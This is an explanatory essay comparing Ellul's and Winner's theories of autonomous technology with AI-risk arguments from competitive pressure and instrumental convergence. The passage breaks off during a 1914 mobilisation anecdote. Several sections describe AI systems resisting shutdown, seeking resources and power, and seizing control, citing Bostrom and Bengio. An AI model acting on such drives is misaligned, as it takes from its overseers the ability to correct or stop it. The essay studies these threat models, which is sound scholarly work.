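# Autonomous Technology and AI Risk: Ellul and Winner Compared with Arguments from Competition and Instrumental Convergence

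## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology is no longer under human direction and follows a course nobody chose. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the idea its best-known form in 1954, and the American political theorist Langdon Winner reworked it in 1977 as a theory of politics. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have reached a similar worry through two other arguments, largely without drawing on either man. One is about competition between AI developers, and the other is about what a capable machine has reason to do once it has a goal.

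All four accounts start from the idea that people made something that no outside power forced on them, and that it is heading somewhere no one decided on. They disagree about what that thing is.

Ellul thought that a civilisation's methods were autonomous. He used the word *technique* for every method, in any field, that people work out rationally for the greatest efficiency. He held that technique develops by its own rules, and that the people who think they steer it mostly go along with it. A school that reorganises itself around standardised tests is as good an example as a factory.

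Winner located the problem in a society's political means, the large technical systems it uses to get things done. People build these systems to serve their goals, find them hard to redirect, and then change their goals to fit the systems. They end up living under arrangements that work much like laws, though no legislature debated them.

According to the argument from competitive pressure, competition between companies or states is out of control. A company or state that spends time on safety may lose to one that doesn't, so each takes risks that all of them would rather avoid. Those that refuse fall behind, and the practices and AI systems that spread are the ones that win, whether or not they are safe.

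The argument from instrumental convergence is that an AI system, whatever its goal, can usually achieve it better by staying switched on and getting more resources. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to resist people who want to stop it, even if nobody built it to be hostile.

### Ellul and Winner

Ellul (1912–1994) grew up poor in Bordeaux. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he discovered Marx in 1930 and felt he finally understood why his father was out of work. He became a Protestant Christian around the same time and rejected communism. The Vichy government dismissed him from his teaching post in 1940. He spent the rest of the war farming and helping the Resistance, then taught the history and sociology of institutions at Bordeaux until 1980. He also sat on the city council for less than a year and came away convinced that politicians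 are powerless against the bureaucracy, an experience that bears on his claim that politics cannot steer technique.

Ellul wrote more than fifty books, and two of them matter here. *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("technique, or the stake of the century") came out in 1954, and its translator could find only one review. The English version, *The Technological Society* (1964), found far more readers, above all in the United States, though its title suggests a book about machines, which are only one part of what Ellul meant by technique. In *The Technological System* (1980), first published in French in 1977, Ellul complained that French intellectuals had started to imitate the Americans by saying "technology," which properly means the study of technique, when they meant technique itself.

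In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) takes his title phrase most directly from Ellul and uses it for every view on which technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". He admits that the idea looks "patently bizarre" and that his own approach is one-sided, but he wants to understand why so many sober people have believed it and what they had noticed. In a review for *Science* quoted by Penguin Random House, Jerome Ravetz distinguished Winner's argument from two blunter ones, that particular groups push technology against the public interest and that technology develops in its own way despite everyone's efforts. Ravetz thought both had some truth in them. He read Winner as making the subtler point that the things people build to satisfy their wants have come to shape what they are able to want.

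### The alignment problem

An AI system is *aligned* when the goals it actually pursues are the ones people meant it to have. The alignment problem is the problem of building systems of which that is true, and of which it stays true as they become more capable. (Which people, and what to do when they disagree, is a hard question of its own.)

A bonus scheme can reward something other than what the manager wants. For example, when a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they learn to hang up on difficult customers. An AI system can also have this problem, and training may leave it with a goal that differs even from the one its designers wrote down.

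The worry that machines could escape human control is older than Ellul's book. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1949 that machines able to learn from experience might come to defy human purposes, and that people would then struggle to regain control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern statement in *Superintelligence* (2014), with the example of a machine that is told only to make paperclips and might turn the whole planet into a paperclip factory. The machine could do this without malice if it were very good at its task.

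### Agents, goals, selection and equilibrium

An *agent* is something that chooses actions for their expected effect on its goals. A driver who takes a side road because she expects traffic on the main one is an agent. A river has no expectations or goals, so it is not an agent even when it bends around a hill. The definition does not require consciousness, so a chess program that picks moves for their effect on its chance of winning is also an agent, though only within the game.

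A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. If a man saves money for a train ticket to visit his sister, the visit is his final goal and the money is an instrumental goal. His neighbour saves for the same ticket because she wants to go to the opera. Their final goals differ, but both want money, which is a simple example of instrumental convergence.

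*Selection* is a change in a population caused by some variants spreading faster than others. Suppose the cafés on a street open at different hours, and the ones that open early get more customers. The late ones close, and new cafés copy the ones that survive. After ten years almost every café opens at six, even if no owner ever changed their hours.

The remaining term comes from game theory, in which a *game* is any situation where each person's result depends partly on what the others choose. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that nobody would do better by changing only their own. At a concert, for example, the evening might be worth 3 points to each person if everybody sits and 2 if everybody stands, because the view is the same but their feet hurt. Someone who stands while the rest sit gets 4, and someone who sits while the rest stand sees nothing and gets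 0. Each person therefore does better by standing, whether the rest sit or stand. Everybody standing is an equilibrium, because anyone who sat down alone would drop from 2 to 0, even though everybody would prefer the 3 they would get if all of them sat.

Some equilibria are much easier to get out of than others. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and a country can agree to switch from one to the other. Once it has switched, no driver has a reason to cheat. But if the audience at a concert agrees to sit, each person is still tempted to stand up again for a better view. Much of the argument about AI races is about which of these cases they resemble.

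The argument from competitive pressure involves both selection and equilibrium, which writers often confuse. At an equilibrium, people respond to an incentive they see, but selection can work without anyone seeing the incentive.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Writers on this subject use the word "autonomous" for three different conditions. Something is *undirected* if nothing outside it sets its course, *self-sustaining* if it produces the conditions for its own continuation, and *goal-pursuing* if it has aims and acts on them. These conditions don't always occur together. A lorry rolling downhill with nobody in the cab is undirected, but it stops at the bottom. A forest fire is also undirected, and it sustains itself because its heat dries and lights the next tree, but it has no aims. A dog off its lead has aims, but it would soon go hungry without its owner.

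The undirected sense of "autonomous" is the oldest. Winner traces it to political and moral thought, where to be autonomous is to govern oneself, free of any external law. Kant said this of the human will. When the word is applied to technology, the external law is human will, so an autonomous technology would be free of it. Ellul accepted this awkward consequence: "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

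Ellul accepts that technique depends on other things. In *The Technological System*, he answers readers who thought he denied this by comparing technique to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it likes but is still not a colony. He allows that a shortage of money can hold technique back and that a government can block it for a time, but he thinks neither ever sets its direction. This claim is more defensible than the one his critics attacked, but it is also harder to test, because almost any example of outside influence can be classed as a mere obstacle or condition.

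Ellul also uses the self-sustaining sense when he claims that each technical advance raises problems that call for further advances. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, builds on this claim and describes technology as a self-referential system, separate from human beings and from the other systems of society. Ellul does not think that technique has aims. He often writes as if it did, saying that it "requires" or "tolerates" things, but Heystee is surely right to read this as a manner of speaking, since technique exists only in what people and their machines do.

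Winner's label covers both the undirected and the self-sustaining senses. He also knows the goal-pursuing sense, from *Frankenstein* and E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", but treats it as a symbol. He writes that when a machine seems to have a life of its own, people are seeing their own activity, cut off from anyone's control. In his view, taking the machine's life literally is the mistake of "vulgar science fiction films".

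Alignment researchers take autonomy literally, which is the plainest difference between the two traditions. The argument from instrumental convergence depends on this literal sense, since only something with a goal can have reasons to seek power. When the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an "autonomous AI system" that could do catastrophic harm, he means a system that acts. Bareis and Ackerl, who write about this debate from outside it, likewise find that it centres on the idea of a power-seeking intelligence that seizes control. The argument from competitive pressure does not require any machine to have goals, because a race can be undirected and can sustain itself for as long as each competitor expects the others to continue.

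Confusing the senses leads to bad objections. Winner reports that the political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the notion of machines developing "a volition of their own", an objection that applies to the goal-pursuing sense but not to Ellul. Seymour Melman, who wrote on the Pentagon, had a better objection: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He wanted readers to look for the officials in charge. This objection does apply to Ellul. It has less force against the argument from competition, because in that argument the officials may themselves be constrained by one another.

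### Two literatures that seldom meet

Winner knew about artificial intelligence. He mentions the debates over it in passing and thanks his MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became one of the field's early critics, for comments on the manuscript. His opening pages also contain a short version of the argument from competition. He quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who observed that technical science made some nations so dominant that others had to take it up, even those whose traditions inclined them against it. Winner presents the passage as another example of runaway technology, but he does not ask at that point whether rivalry between nations explains why technology escapes control.

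In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the family of views that stress technology's own momentum and its power over society, Allan Dafoe attributed both to military and economic competition. He went on to found the Centre for the Governance of AI and then to lead frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so he has worked on both the theory of technology and AI risk. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed Winner, Ellul and the historian Lewis Mumford before turning to whether artificial general intelligence is bound to arrive. He said that a later generation of scholars, the constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about, found people making decisions, and dismissed the determinists' larger claims. When he arrived at Cornell as a doctoral student, his department told him that technological determinism was a straw man. This may be part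 of why AI researchers never picked up Ellul and Winner, since the scholars best placed to introduce them had stopped taking the question seriously.

Even Dafoe is a little unfair to Winner. He counts him among the writers who "really did endow technology with this kind of agency", a reading that Winner took care to reject.

Heystee contrasts Ellul directly with Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, and argues that the future loss of control they fear has already happened. The paper is one of a small group of works from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, along with Lovasz's article and Commonweal's *More than Machines?* (2023), which presents Ellul to general readers as a guide to AI's real threat. Heystee relies mostly on Bostrom's book and one report by the Center to describe the alignment side, and mentions Winner only in a single footnote.

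### What is in dispute

Ellul's view implies that technology would keep advancing even if nobody had a rival, because he thinks technical problems lead to technical solutions regardless. If Dafoe is right that competition drives much of this advance, then a treaty or a single dominant power could slow it a great deal.

Another distinction is whether a system or an agent escapes control. People can try to confine, reprogram or switch off an agent, and much alignment research is about how to do this. These remedies don't apply when what is out of control is the way a whole society operates.

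The arguments also differ on whether people can refuse a technology. Ellul thought that once people know the most efficient method, they have no real choice about adopting it. According to the argument from competition, they can refuse, but only if their rivals refuse too and each side can trust the other to keep its word. If the argument from instrumental convergence is sound, they must also refuse before the machine is capable enough to resist.

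## Ellul's case that technique develops by its own rules

Ellul came to study technique through Marx. According to *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), he noticed that the Soviet and capitalist economies had much the same aim, to expand industry whatever the consequences. His friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geographer, had already persuaded him that technology mattered more than it had in Marx's day. Ellul concluded that technique was replacing capitalism as "the most decisive factor" in how societies change.

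That would make technique powerful, but not yet autonomous. An army is powerful, but a government can still order it home. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul tries to show that nobody has that kind of control over technique.

### Old techniques and modern technique

In the broadest sense, a technique is any operation done by a set method to get a particular result, such as striking a flint to make a spark. People have always had techniques, and Ellul does not object to them. Modern technique begins when people compare their methods, measure the results and look for the best one in every part of life. His definition describes its methods as "rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency (for a given stage of development)". The words in brackets mean that "absolute" refers to the best method available at the time, so a method from 1954 could qualify and still look clumsy ten years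 later.

Ellul thinks that older societies kept their techniques within narrow limits. People used them for a few tasks and left the rest of life to custom and improvisation. They had few tools for any one task and rarely tried to perfect them, so a worker's skill had to make up for a bad tool. Communities were also closed, so a method that worked well in one valley might never reach the next. Heystee stresses that people could therefore fit their techniques to the life they already wanted to lead. For example, a village could keep a holy day at harvest time even if it lost some grain by doing so.

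Ellul overstates the contrast. He writes of the older world that "there was no transmission, only fruitless gropings", but paper and gunpowder both travelled from China to Europe long before the industrial age. They took centuries to arrive, though, and his argument only requires that transmission was slow.

He dates the change to the end of the eighteenth century and the start of the nineteenth, when five conditions happened to coincide:

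- a long build-up of technical experience
- a growing population
- an economy that suited new methods, because it was stable enough for investment and still open to change
- a "plastic" society, in which old taboos and tight local groups had lost their hold
- a clear technical intention, meaning that people in government, business and science deliberately set out to develop techniques

On this account modern technique began by accident. Heystee contrasts this with the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who saw technique as the outcome of a destiny thousands of years old. Ellul spends little time on the origins, and the Canadian philosopher George Grant thought this one of the book's main weaknesses. Grant had a point. Population, the economy and the structure of society are exactly the kinds of outside influence that Ellul says no longer determine anything. He therefore has to explain why they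 mattered in 1800 and stopped mattering later. His explanation is a list of six characteristics of modern technique. (He adds that it is also rational and artificial, but thinks everyone knows that already.)

### Automatism

Ellul uses the term "automatism" for the lack of real choice once people know the most efficient method. Suppose an engineer compares two pumps and finds that one moves more water for the same fuel. The engineer then has no more to decide than someone asked whether 4 is greater than 3. Ellul says a person in this position is only "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques". Most people don't mind, because the results are good. Armies that choose this way win wars, and factories produce more.

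One of Ellul's examples is surgery. He says that once surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, it is no longer an object of choice. This is a poor description of patients, who often turn down operations because of their age, the pain or the months of recovery. The example works better for hospitals, because a large hospital would find it very hard not to offer an operation its surgeons can perform, and its managers would probably not describe offering it as a decision.

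### Self-augmentation

Automatism explains why people adopt a better method when they have one, but not why better methods keep appearing. Ellul explains the latter by self-augmentation, the growth of technique out of earlier technique, which is the most original part of his case.

Technique grows partly because people use new techniques to solve the problems that earlier ones created. The assembly line produces more goods, but it makes the work dull and exhausting. Elwell shows that Ellul, in *The Technological System*, treats mass entertainment as one of the remedies, "thoroughly indispensable in making up for the uninteresting work". Mass entertainment then needs broadcasting, advertising and audience measurement, each of which has its own problems. Heystee extends the argument to AI. Earlier technologies produced more data than people could handle, so engineers developed software to recognise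 images and process language, and that software will create further problems for engineers to solve.

Existing techniques also create openings for new ones. One discovery is often useful in several fields, as the internal combustion engine was for both the car and the submarine. Discoveries also combine, so the more techniques there are, the more combinations are possible. Ellul adds that most progress consists of small improvements by forgotten people, so the individual inventor matters very little. He writes that a discovery follows "almost of necessity" from earlier ones, and that "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative".

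The history of invention gives Ellul some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, which suggests that the world would have had telephones without either of them. But this only shows that one inventor could replace another, not that telephones would have arrived in a society where nobody wanted to invent or pay for them.

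Ellul sums up self-augmentation in two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, though people may lose techniques if the whole society collapses. The second is that technical progress tends to be geometric, multiplying by the same amount each time (10, 20, 40), rather than arithmetic, adding the same amount each time (10, 20, 30). Ellul allows that particular fields stall from time to time.

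A toy calculation shows why he expected growth to speed up. Suppose any two techniques might combine into a new one. Ten techniques form 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 20 form 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

However, a possible pair is not yet a technique, and what happens next depends on how many of the pairs are any use. If one pair in five works, the first 45 yield 9 new techniques. That makes 19 techniques, which have 126 pairs nobody has tried yet, and at the same rate these yield about 25 more. Growth is speeding up. But if only one pair in 45 works, the first round yields a single new technique. It adds just 10 untried pairs, and there are about four chances in five that none of them works, in which case growth stops. The combinations are there in both cases, so they can't be what guarantees the growth. (Nor is either pattern strictly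 geometric. Ellul uses the word loosely, for growth that gets faster.)

These numbers also don't explain why anyone would take up the combinations. Someone has to notice that two techniques might go together, pay for the attempt and persuade other people to use the result. Ellul answers that modern people are so enthusiastic about technique that they look for improvements in every trade. He may well be right, but enthusiasm is a human attitude, and he had said that human factors no longer explain technical progress.

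Elwell, who is sympathetic to Ellul, thinks Ellul plays down the role of governments and companies. His example is ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, which the Allied military wanted for calculating the paths of artillery shells. Its radio valves were already familiar technology, so a follower of Ellul could call the machine a new combination of old parts. But the combination was expensive, and an army at war paid for it. Whether governments and companies would pay without rivals is a separate question, and Ellul says a little about rivalry and defeat.

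### Unity, linking and universalism

Ellul also argues that we can't keep the good techniques and drop the bad ones, because all the separate techniques form a single whole. He calls this characteristic *unicité*, which his translator rendered as "monism", though "unity" is closer. In his example, police methods depend on those of propaganda, administration and economics. An economy organised for productivity has no place for people who produce nothing, so the police have to find ways of putting them to work.

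Under unity, Ellul also argues that a technique can't be separated from its use, because a technique is a way of acting and so already is a use. He therefore rejects the common view that a car is neither good nor bad and that everything depends on the driver. In his view, a man who deliberately runs over his neighbour isn't applying the technique of driving badly, because he isn't applying it at all. What people call the good and bad uses of technique are then mostly its different effects, which occur together. Ellul's best-known example is the atomic bomb, which he thought was a necessary stage on the way to nuclear power.

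Techniques depend on one another, but some depend on each other much more than others. A country can ban a pesticide without giving up tractors, for example. Ellul's conclusion that people can't reject parts of technique without rejecting all of it would follow only if all techniques were equally dependent on one another, and he gives no reason to think they are.

The necessary linking of techniques is the historical side of unity. Ellul argues that techniques became connected because each one created a need for the next. More productive machines needed new commercial methods to sell what they made. Large-scale production and consumption drew people into cities, which called for urban planning and for mass amusements to make city life bearable. Employers needed ways of organising labour, and schools had to train a technical workforce. Someone was solving a real problem at each stage, but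 nobody planned the whole sequence.

Universalism is the claim that technique has spread across the world and into every part of life. Ports and railways look much alike from one country to the next, and the remaining differences have more to do with climate and resources than with custom. Even a novelist or a painter depends on finance and telecommunications to reach the public. In the past a civilisation contained its techniques, but now, Ellul writes, "technique has taken over the whole of civilization".

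### How autonomy is supposed to follow

Autonomy is the last characteristic of technique that Ellul discusses in *The Technological Society*. Heystee calls it the "crowning" characteristic and admits that Ellul makes little effort to prove it there, because Ellul thinks the other five have already done so. Readers therefore have to put together the argument for autonomy from those five.

Ellul's argument is roughly that people adopt the most efficient method they know. This creates new problems and opportunities, which they deal with by further methods. They can't adopt only the parts of technique they like, because the parts developed together and depend on one another. This now happens in every country and every part of life, so nobody is left outside with a different standard and the power to enforce it. If all of this is true, nothing outside technique sets its course.

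Ellul draws the practical conclusion that "neither economic nor political evolution conditions technical progress", and that technical progress instead conditions them. He also draws a moral conclusion, that technique "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitations". He thinks efficiency has become a morality of its own, so that people who set out to ask whether a method is right increasingly end up asking whether it works.

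The practical conclusion is hard to test with Ellul's own examples. One might say that workers moved to the cities because factory owners wanted to get rich. Heystee explains that, for Ellul, the deeper cause was the technical problem of distributing and consuming everything the factories made. But the owners got rich by solving that problem, so the events fit both explanations and don't show which cause was deeper.

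Ellul also moves too quickly from universalism to autonomy. Technique can be present in every field while each field still applies other standards. A judge works with standard forms, a computerised calendar and targets for closing cases, but still has to decide whether a witness is lying and what sentence would be just. Ellul would say that the targets are gradually taking priority over these judgments. He may be right, but he would need to show it separately, because it doesn't follow from the fact that courts use techniques.

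### What changed in 1977

*The Technological System* keeps most of this but divides the characteristics into two groups. Autonomy, unity and universality describe technique as it is, while self-augmentation and automatism describe how it progresses. In 1954 autonomy came last, as the result of the other characteristics. Now it comes first, and in a passage that Elwell quotes, Ellul calls it "the very condition of technological development". Ellul could hold both views, since on Heystee's reading autonomy also strengthens the characteristics that produce it. But only the earlier order gives a skeptic a reason to believe that technique is autonomous.

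The later book also says much more about how techniques form a system, in which a change to one part affects the others. Together they make up the environment people live in, as nature once did. Ellul distinguishes this system from industrialism, which *The Technological System* describes as centralised, hierarchical and creating more, and more draining, work. Modern technology, in his account, tends toward decentralisation and flexibility "if allowed to act". He cites Radovan Richta, a Czech philosopher who explained the failure of Soviet socialism by its leaders' refusal to move from the industrial model to the technological one. This example is awkward for Ellul because, if Richta was right, the Soviet leaders had a more effective way of organising production within reach and did not adopt it for decades. Automatism would not lead us to expect that.

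Ellul argues that the computer finally turned a collection of connected techniques into a system. The railways, the telephone network, the power supply and other large technical sectors had grown up more or less separately, and people had to coordinate them by hand. Computers let information pass quickly between these sectors. His claim is about coordination and doesn't depend on computers being intelligent.

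He also argues that the system has no feedback, meaning that it can't correct itself. A thermostat has feedback because it turns down the heating when the room gets too warm. According to Ellul, when a technology does damage, people usually leave the source alone and add another technology to deal with the effects. If traffic pollutes the air, for example, they fit filters and build ring roads but keep driving. Only human beings could change the source, but they live inside the system, and their education and comforts have adapted them to it.

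This describes a great deal of environmental policy, but there are clear exceptions, such as leaded petrol. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Governments started to restrict it in the 1970s because it was poisoning people, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Removing the lead corrected the problem at its source. If the correction came from politics, then politics can direct technique, which counts against autonomy. If it came from within the system, because scientists measured the harm and engineers found a substitute, then the system does have feedback. Ellul could fairly point out that the correction took about a century, but that would only show that the feedback is slow.

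Ellul never considered any of this a change of mind. In *The Technological Bluff* (1988), he wrote of his first book, "I have no need to correct or modify anything."

### The room Ellul leaves for freedom

In the same passage he complained that French readers had labelled him "anti-technique" and reactionary, and had then seen no point in reading his other books. He also objected to the charge of fatalism. In his foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, he said he was describing what would happen if nothing intervened, and he named three things that could prove him wrong. A general war might destroy the technological society, God might intervene, or enough people might recognise the threat to their inner lives and decide to assert their freedom.

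Ellul did not deny that individuals make free choices, but he thought these choices don't show up at the level of society as a whole, much as one driver's decision to stay at home makes no difference to a traffic forecast. He believed that people have to keep winning their freedom, that they start by seeing what determines them, and that those who assume they are already free are the easiest to control. He made the same argument about propaganda. Elwell reports that he wanted people to become "aware of their frailty and their vulnerability".

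His own life fits this better than it fits fatalism. He gave up on politics in 1947, but he then spent nearly twenty years working with young people at risk of delinquency, and from 1968 he campaigned against nuclear power stations, among other things. The New Atlantis rightly calls it "unjust and superficial" to treat him as a doomsayer, but his theory is still very bleak. Apart from a catastrophic war, the only escape it leaves in human hands is a mass change of mind, which is unlikely on his account because advertising, schooling and entertainment have adapted people to life as it is.

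### Is automatism true by definition?

Ellul's argument depends more on automatism than on any other characteristic. Without it, self-augmentation only gives people a growing list of things they could do. Automatism is also the weakest step, because it may be true merely by definition.

Suppose a town council learns that replacing its four small libraries with one large one would let it lend more books for less money. The councillors keep the small ones because elderly people like to walk to them. They knew the most efficient method and rejected it, which seems to contradict automatism. But on Heystee's reading of Ellul, work stops being technical to the extent that the person doing it makes a meaningful choice. The council's decision was therefore not technical, and automatism doesn't apply to it. The same reasoning would exclude any other counterexample. Automatism is then only the claim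 that people who choose by efficiency alone choose the most efficient option, which nobody would dispute.

Efficiency also compares what people get with what they put in, so someone has to decide what counts as a result. If the council counts books lent, the large library is better, but if it counts elderly people who leave the house, the small ones may be better. People can calculate which method is best only after choosing what to count, and Ellul's comparison with 4 and 3 leaves that choice out.

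A defender of Ellul can answer both points by restating automatism as a trend instead of a law. Ellul admits that people still make choices that aren't technical, but he claims that such choices are becoming rarer and less effective because technical organisations systematically exclude them. This claim isn't true by definition, because it can be tested. One could follow the libraries for thirty years and see whether councils increasingly defend them by their cost per loan, and whether the ones that refuse lose their funding. The defender could say something similar about what people count. People do choose what to count, but because technical methods need numbers, those who use them tend to count what is easy to count, such as loans, and leave out what isn't, such as a conversation at the desk.

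This is a much better argument, though weaker than Ellul thought. A trend can slow down, differ between countries, or be strong in hospitals and almost absent from friendships. Ellul supports his argument with examples, many of them shrewd, but he never counts anything, so it is hard to tell how far the trend has gone.

The trend also depends on councils losing out when they ignore the cost per loan. The obvious reasons are that a ministry may cut their grant or voters may compare their taxes with the next town's. A firm in the same position would lose customers to a cheaper competitor. These are ordinary economic and political pressures, which Ellul had said no longer determine the course of technique.

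## Winner's case that people adapt their ends to their machines

Unlike Ellul, Winner accepts that economic and political pressures help steer technology. He grants, for example, that markets influence what inventors work on. He learned a great deal from Ellul but compared Ellul's work to "an elaborate hall of mirrors", because Ellul treats every apparent exception to technique as more technique. Winner divides the idea of autonomous technology into several smaller claims, some of which could be true even if others were false.

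### "What governs?"

Political scientists usually ask who governs. Liberals look for the interest groups that get their way, and Marxists look for the class that owns the factories. Winner thinks this is a fair question, but he also asks "What governs?", meaning which constraints anyone in power would have to obey.

Suppose an election replaces one energy minister with another who disagrees with her about almost everything. The new minister can change the taxes and perhaps nationalise the power companies. But hospitals, trains and water pumps will still need electricity, and he will spend much of his time, as she did, keeping supply ahead of demand. To learn what governs them both, one would look at the needs that neither could refuse to meet, rather than at the differences between them.

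Winner accepts that people make decisions. He compares society to a car that has a driver but doesn't always respond to the wheel as the driver expects.

### Drift

Sometimes the side effects of new technologies accumulate faster than anyone can foresee or correct them, and a society changes in ways nobody chose. Winner calls this technological drift. His best example comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s.

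A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders soon found that they could do the annual roundup in a single operation with snowmobiles. They no longer had to spend the winter near their reindeer, so the animals went wild again. The reindeer also had fewer calves, possibly because the chases exhausted the pregnant females. The machines cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding. A highly equal society became an unequal one "almost overnight".

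The herders had good reasons to buy snowmobiles, but nobody chose the new inequality. Pelto found that the machine was not its only cause, since some herders learned the new skills and handled money much better than others.

Winner knows that unintended consequences are nothing new, and quotes a poem about them by Solon of Athens. He finds the attitude of modern societies towards them distinctive. People who introduce a new technology rarely try to prevent its side effects, because they expect some of the surprises to be pleasant and accept the rest as a necessary part of progress. He says that unintended consequences are therefore "not not intended", and calls the pattern "a voluntary determinism".

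Drift is a particular problem for democracies that rely on interest groups, because people can't organise against a harm they don't know about. Winner calls the usual result "barndoor closure", after the farmer who shuts the door once the horses have gone. He complains that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists took its effects on them seriously. The complaint is unfair to the researchers, some of whom published a large British study in 1958, but by then millions of families already owned a television.

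He also admits that people could have foreseen many of these harms, such as the growing noise in cities, so drift is partly due to neglect. This claim is weaker than Ellul's but more hopeful, because people can stop neglecting things.

### The technological imperative

A technology also works only if people meet certain conditions, and they often have to change many other things to do so. Winner calls this the technological imperative. Cars, for example, need fuel, roads and mechanics. He points out that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them.

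These conditions have conditions of their own. Winner borrows an example from the historian David Landes. The textile machines of the industrial revolution needed power, so manufacturers needed coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving all these goods called for railways and steamships, which used more iron and coal.

This is close to what Ellul called the necessary linking of techniques, but for Winner the necessity is conditional. If people want a certain result and have chosen a technology to get it, they must supply whatever that technology needs. They could have chosen something else, at least at the start.

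People find it much harder to choose something else once they depend on the technology to live. Winner takes the word *apraxia* from medicine, where it means an inability to make coordinated movements, and uses it for the breakdown of a whole system when one important link fails. His example is the blackout of 1965 in the north-eastern United States. People are so afraid of such a breakdown that anyone who suggests using less electricity sounds mad or malicious.

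Winner says that having a technology is like having a child, since one decision commits people to years of others that they did not foresee. The comparison makes the imperative seem ordinary, because parents have to keep buying shoes and nobody takes that as evidence that technology is out of control. But parents usually chose to have the child, while most people who have to support a power grid were born after someone else built it.

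### Reverse adaptation

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". This reverses the way people normally think of tools, in which they decide what they want, choose a tool for that purpose, and judge the result by what they wanted.

American college entrance tests are a good example. Computers marked them, so they consisted of multiple-choice questions, and pupils spent much of their last school year practising for the tests. The tests left out writing because the computers couldn't mark it, not because anyone had decided it was unimportant. An official of the testing organisation worried that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not include it.

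Reverse adaptation is slightly different from what happens in a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish. The manager there still wants satisfied customers and can see that the bonus scheme has gone wrong. In reverse adaptation, the manager would gradually come to think that good service means short calls, so nobody would notice the mistake.

Winner gives two main reasons why people adapt their ends to their machines. People who have to be fast and efficient at work get used to judging everything that way, including their leisure. He makes fun of speed-reading courses, which treat a book as so many words to get through per minute. Institutions also tend to take their goals for granted and argue only about methods, so a question about whether to do something turns into one about how to do it.

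General wishes also turn into specific ones. A wish to get around becomes a need for a car, and so for everything a car requires. Winner remarks that he votes for the whole electricity network each time he switches on his typewriter.

However, a change of aims isn't always a loss. Someone who buys a piano to play carols may discover that she wants to compose. Winner has no clear test to distinguish this from reverse adaptation, and he needs one because people have always learned what they want partly from what is available.

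### How large organisations reshape their surroundings

Winner thinks reverse adaptation matters most in what he calls megatechnical systems, such as railways, power companies and armed forces. These systems are expensive and complicated, and they depend on customers, suppliers and governments that their managers don't control. The managers try to make these outsiders more predictable, and eventually start to manage the purposes their organisation was meant to serve. Winner describes five ways they do this.

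Winner argues that organisations control their markets. He follows the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who observed that a large firm can buy its suppliers, use its size to dictate prices, or sign contracts that fix prices and quantities for years. Customers then have much less influence over what the firm makes.

They also influence the politicians and officials who are supposed to regulate them. Winner mentions the millions that Standard Oil spent fighting pollution laws, but he thinks the best examples are public bodies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps has no shareholders, so profit can't explain its behaviour.

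When an organisation finishes its job, its leaders look for a new mission that suits its equipment and staff. After NASA put men on the Moon in 1969, it proposed a space shuttle, asteroid colonies and trips to several planets. Winner noticed that every project rested on the same argument, that the country must not let such a good team fall apart.

Organisations promote the needs they serve, mostly by advertising. Winner refuses to call these needs false, since a man who says he must have an automatic garage door really feels that way. But Winner argues that the need can't direct the companies that meet it, because it isn't independent of them.

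Finally, these organisations find a crisis that justifies their expansion, usually a threat or a shortage. When Congress lost interest in new weapons, the Department of Defense could produce intelligence of a convenient "gap", and the armed forces of two continents could each point to the other's growth to justify its own. Outsiders can't easily check claims of a shortage because the organisation often has most of the relevant information. Some power companies combined this with the previous method by advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

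Managers have reasons to secure money, customers and freedom of action, whatever their organisation's purpose. Alignment researchers expect much the same of AI agents with very different goals.

Winner expects large organisations to behave in these ways more often as they take over more of life, but he does not say that all of them do. His evidence is a series of well-chosen examples. He suggests measuring how much of the US federal budget goes to goals that the technical systems set for themselves, but he never does it. Some of his examples also count against him, because the organisations tried to set their own goals but didn't always succeed. He lists the American supersonic airliner among the projects that organisations pushed for their own sake, but Congress stopped paying for it in 1971. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975.

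### The loss of agency

People can also lose control of a system because nobody understands it. Winner points out that as human knowledge grows, the share of it any one person can master shrinks, so everyone has to take most of the technical world on trust. This does little harm to an airline passenger, who only needs the plane to arrive, but it is more serious when the people in charge of a system don't understand it.

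On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm ordered a general mobilisation, which started Germany's plan for a war on two fronts. A single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway wagons, and the timetable specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the attack in the west, but Moltke answered that it could not be done.

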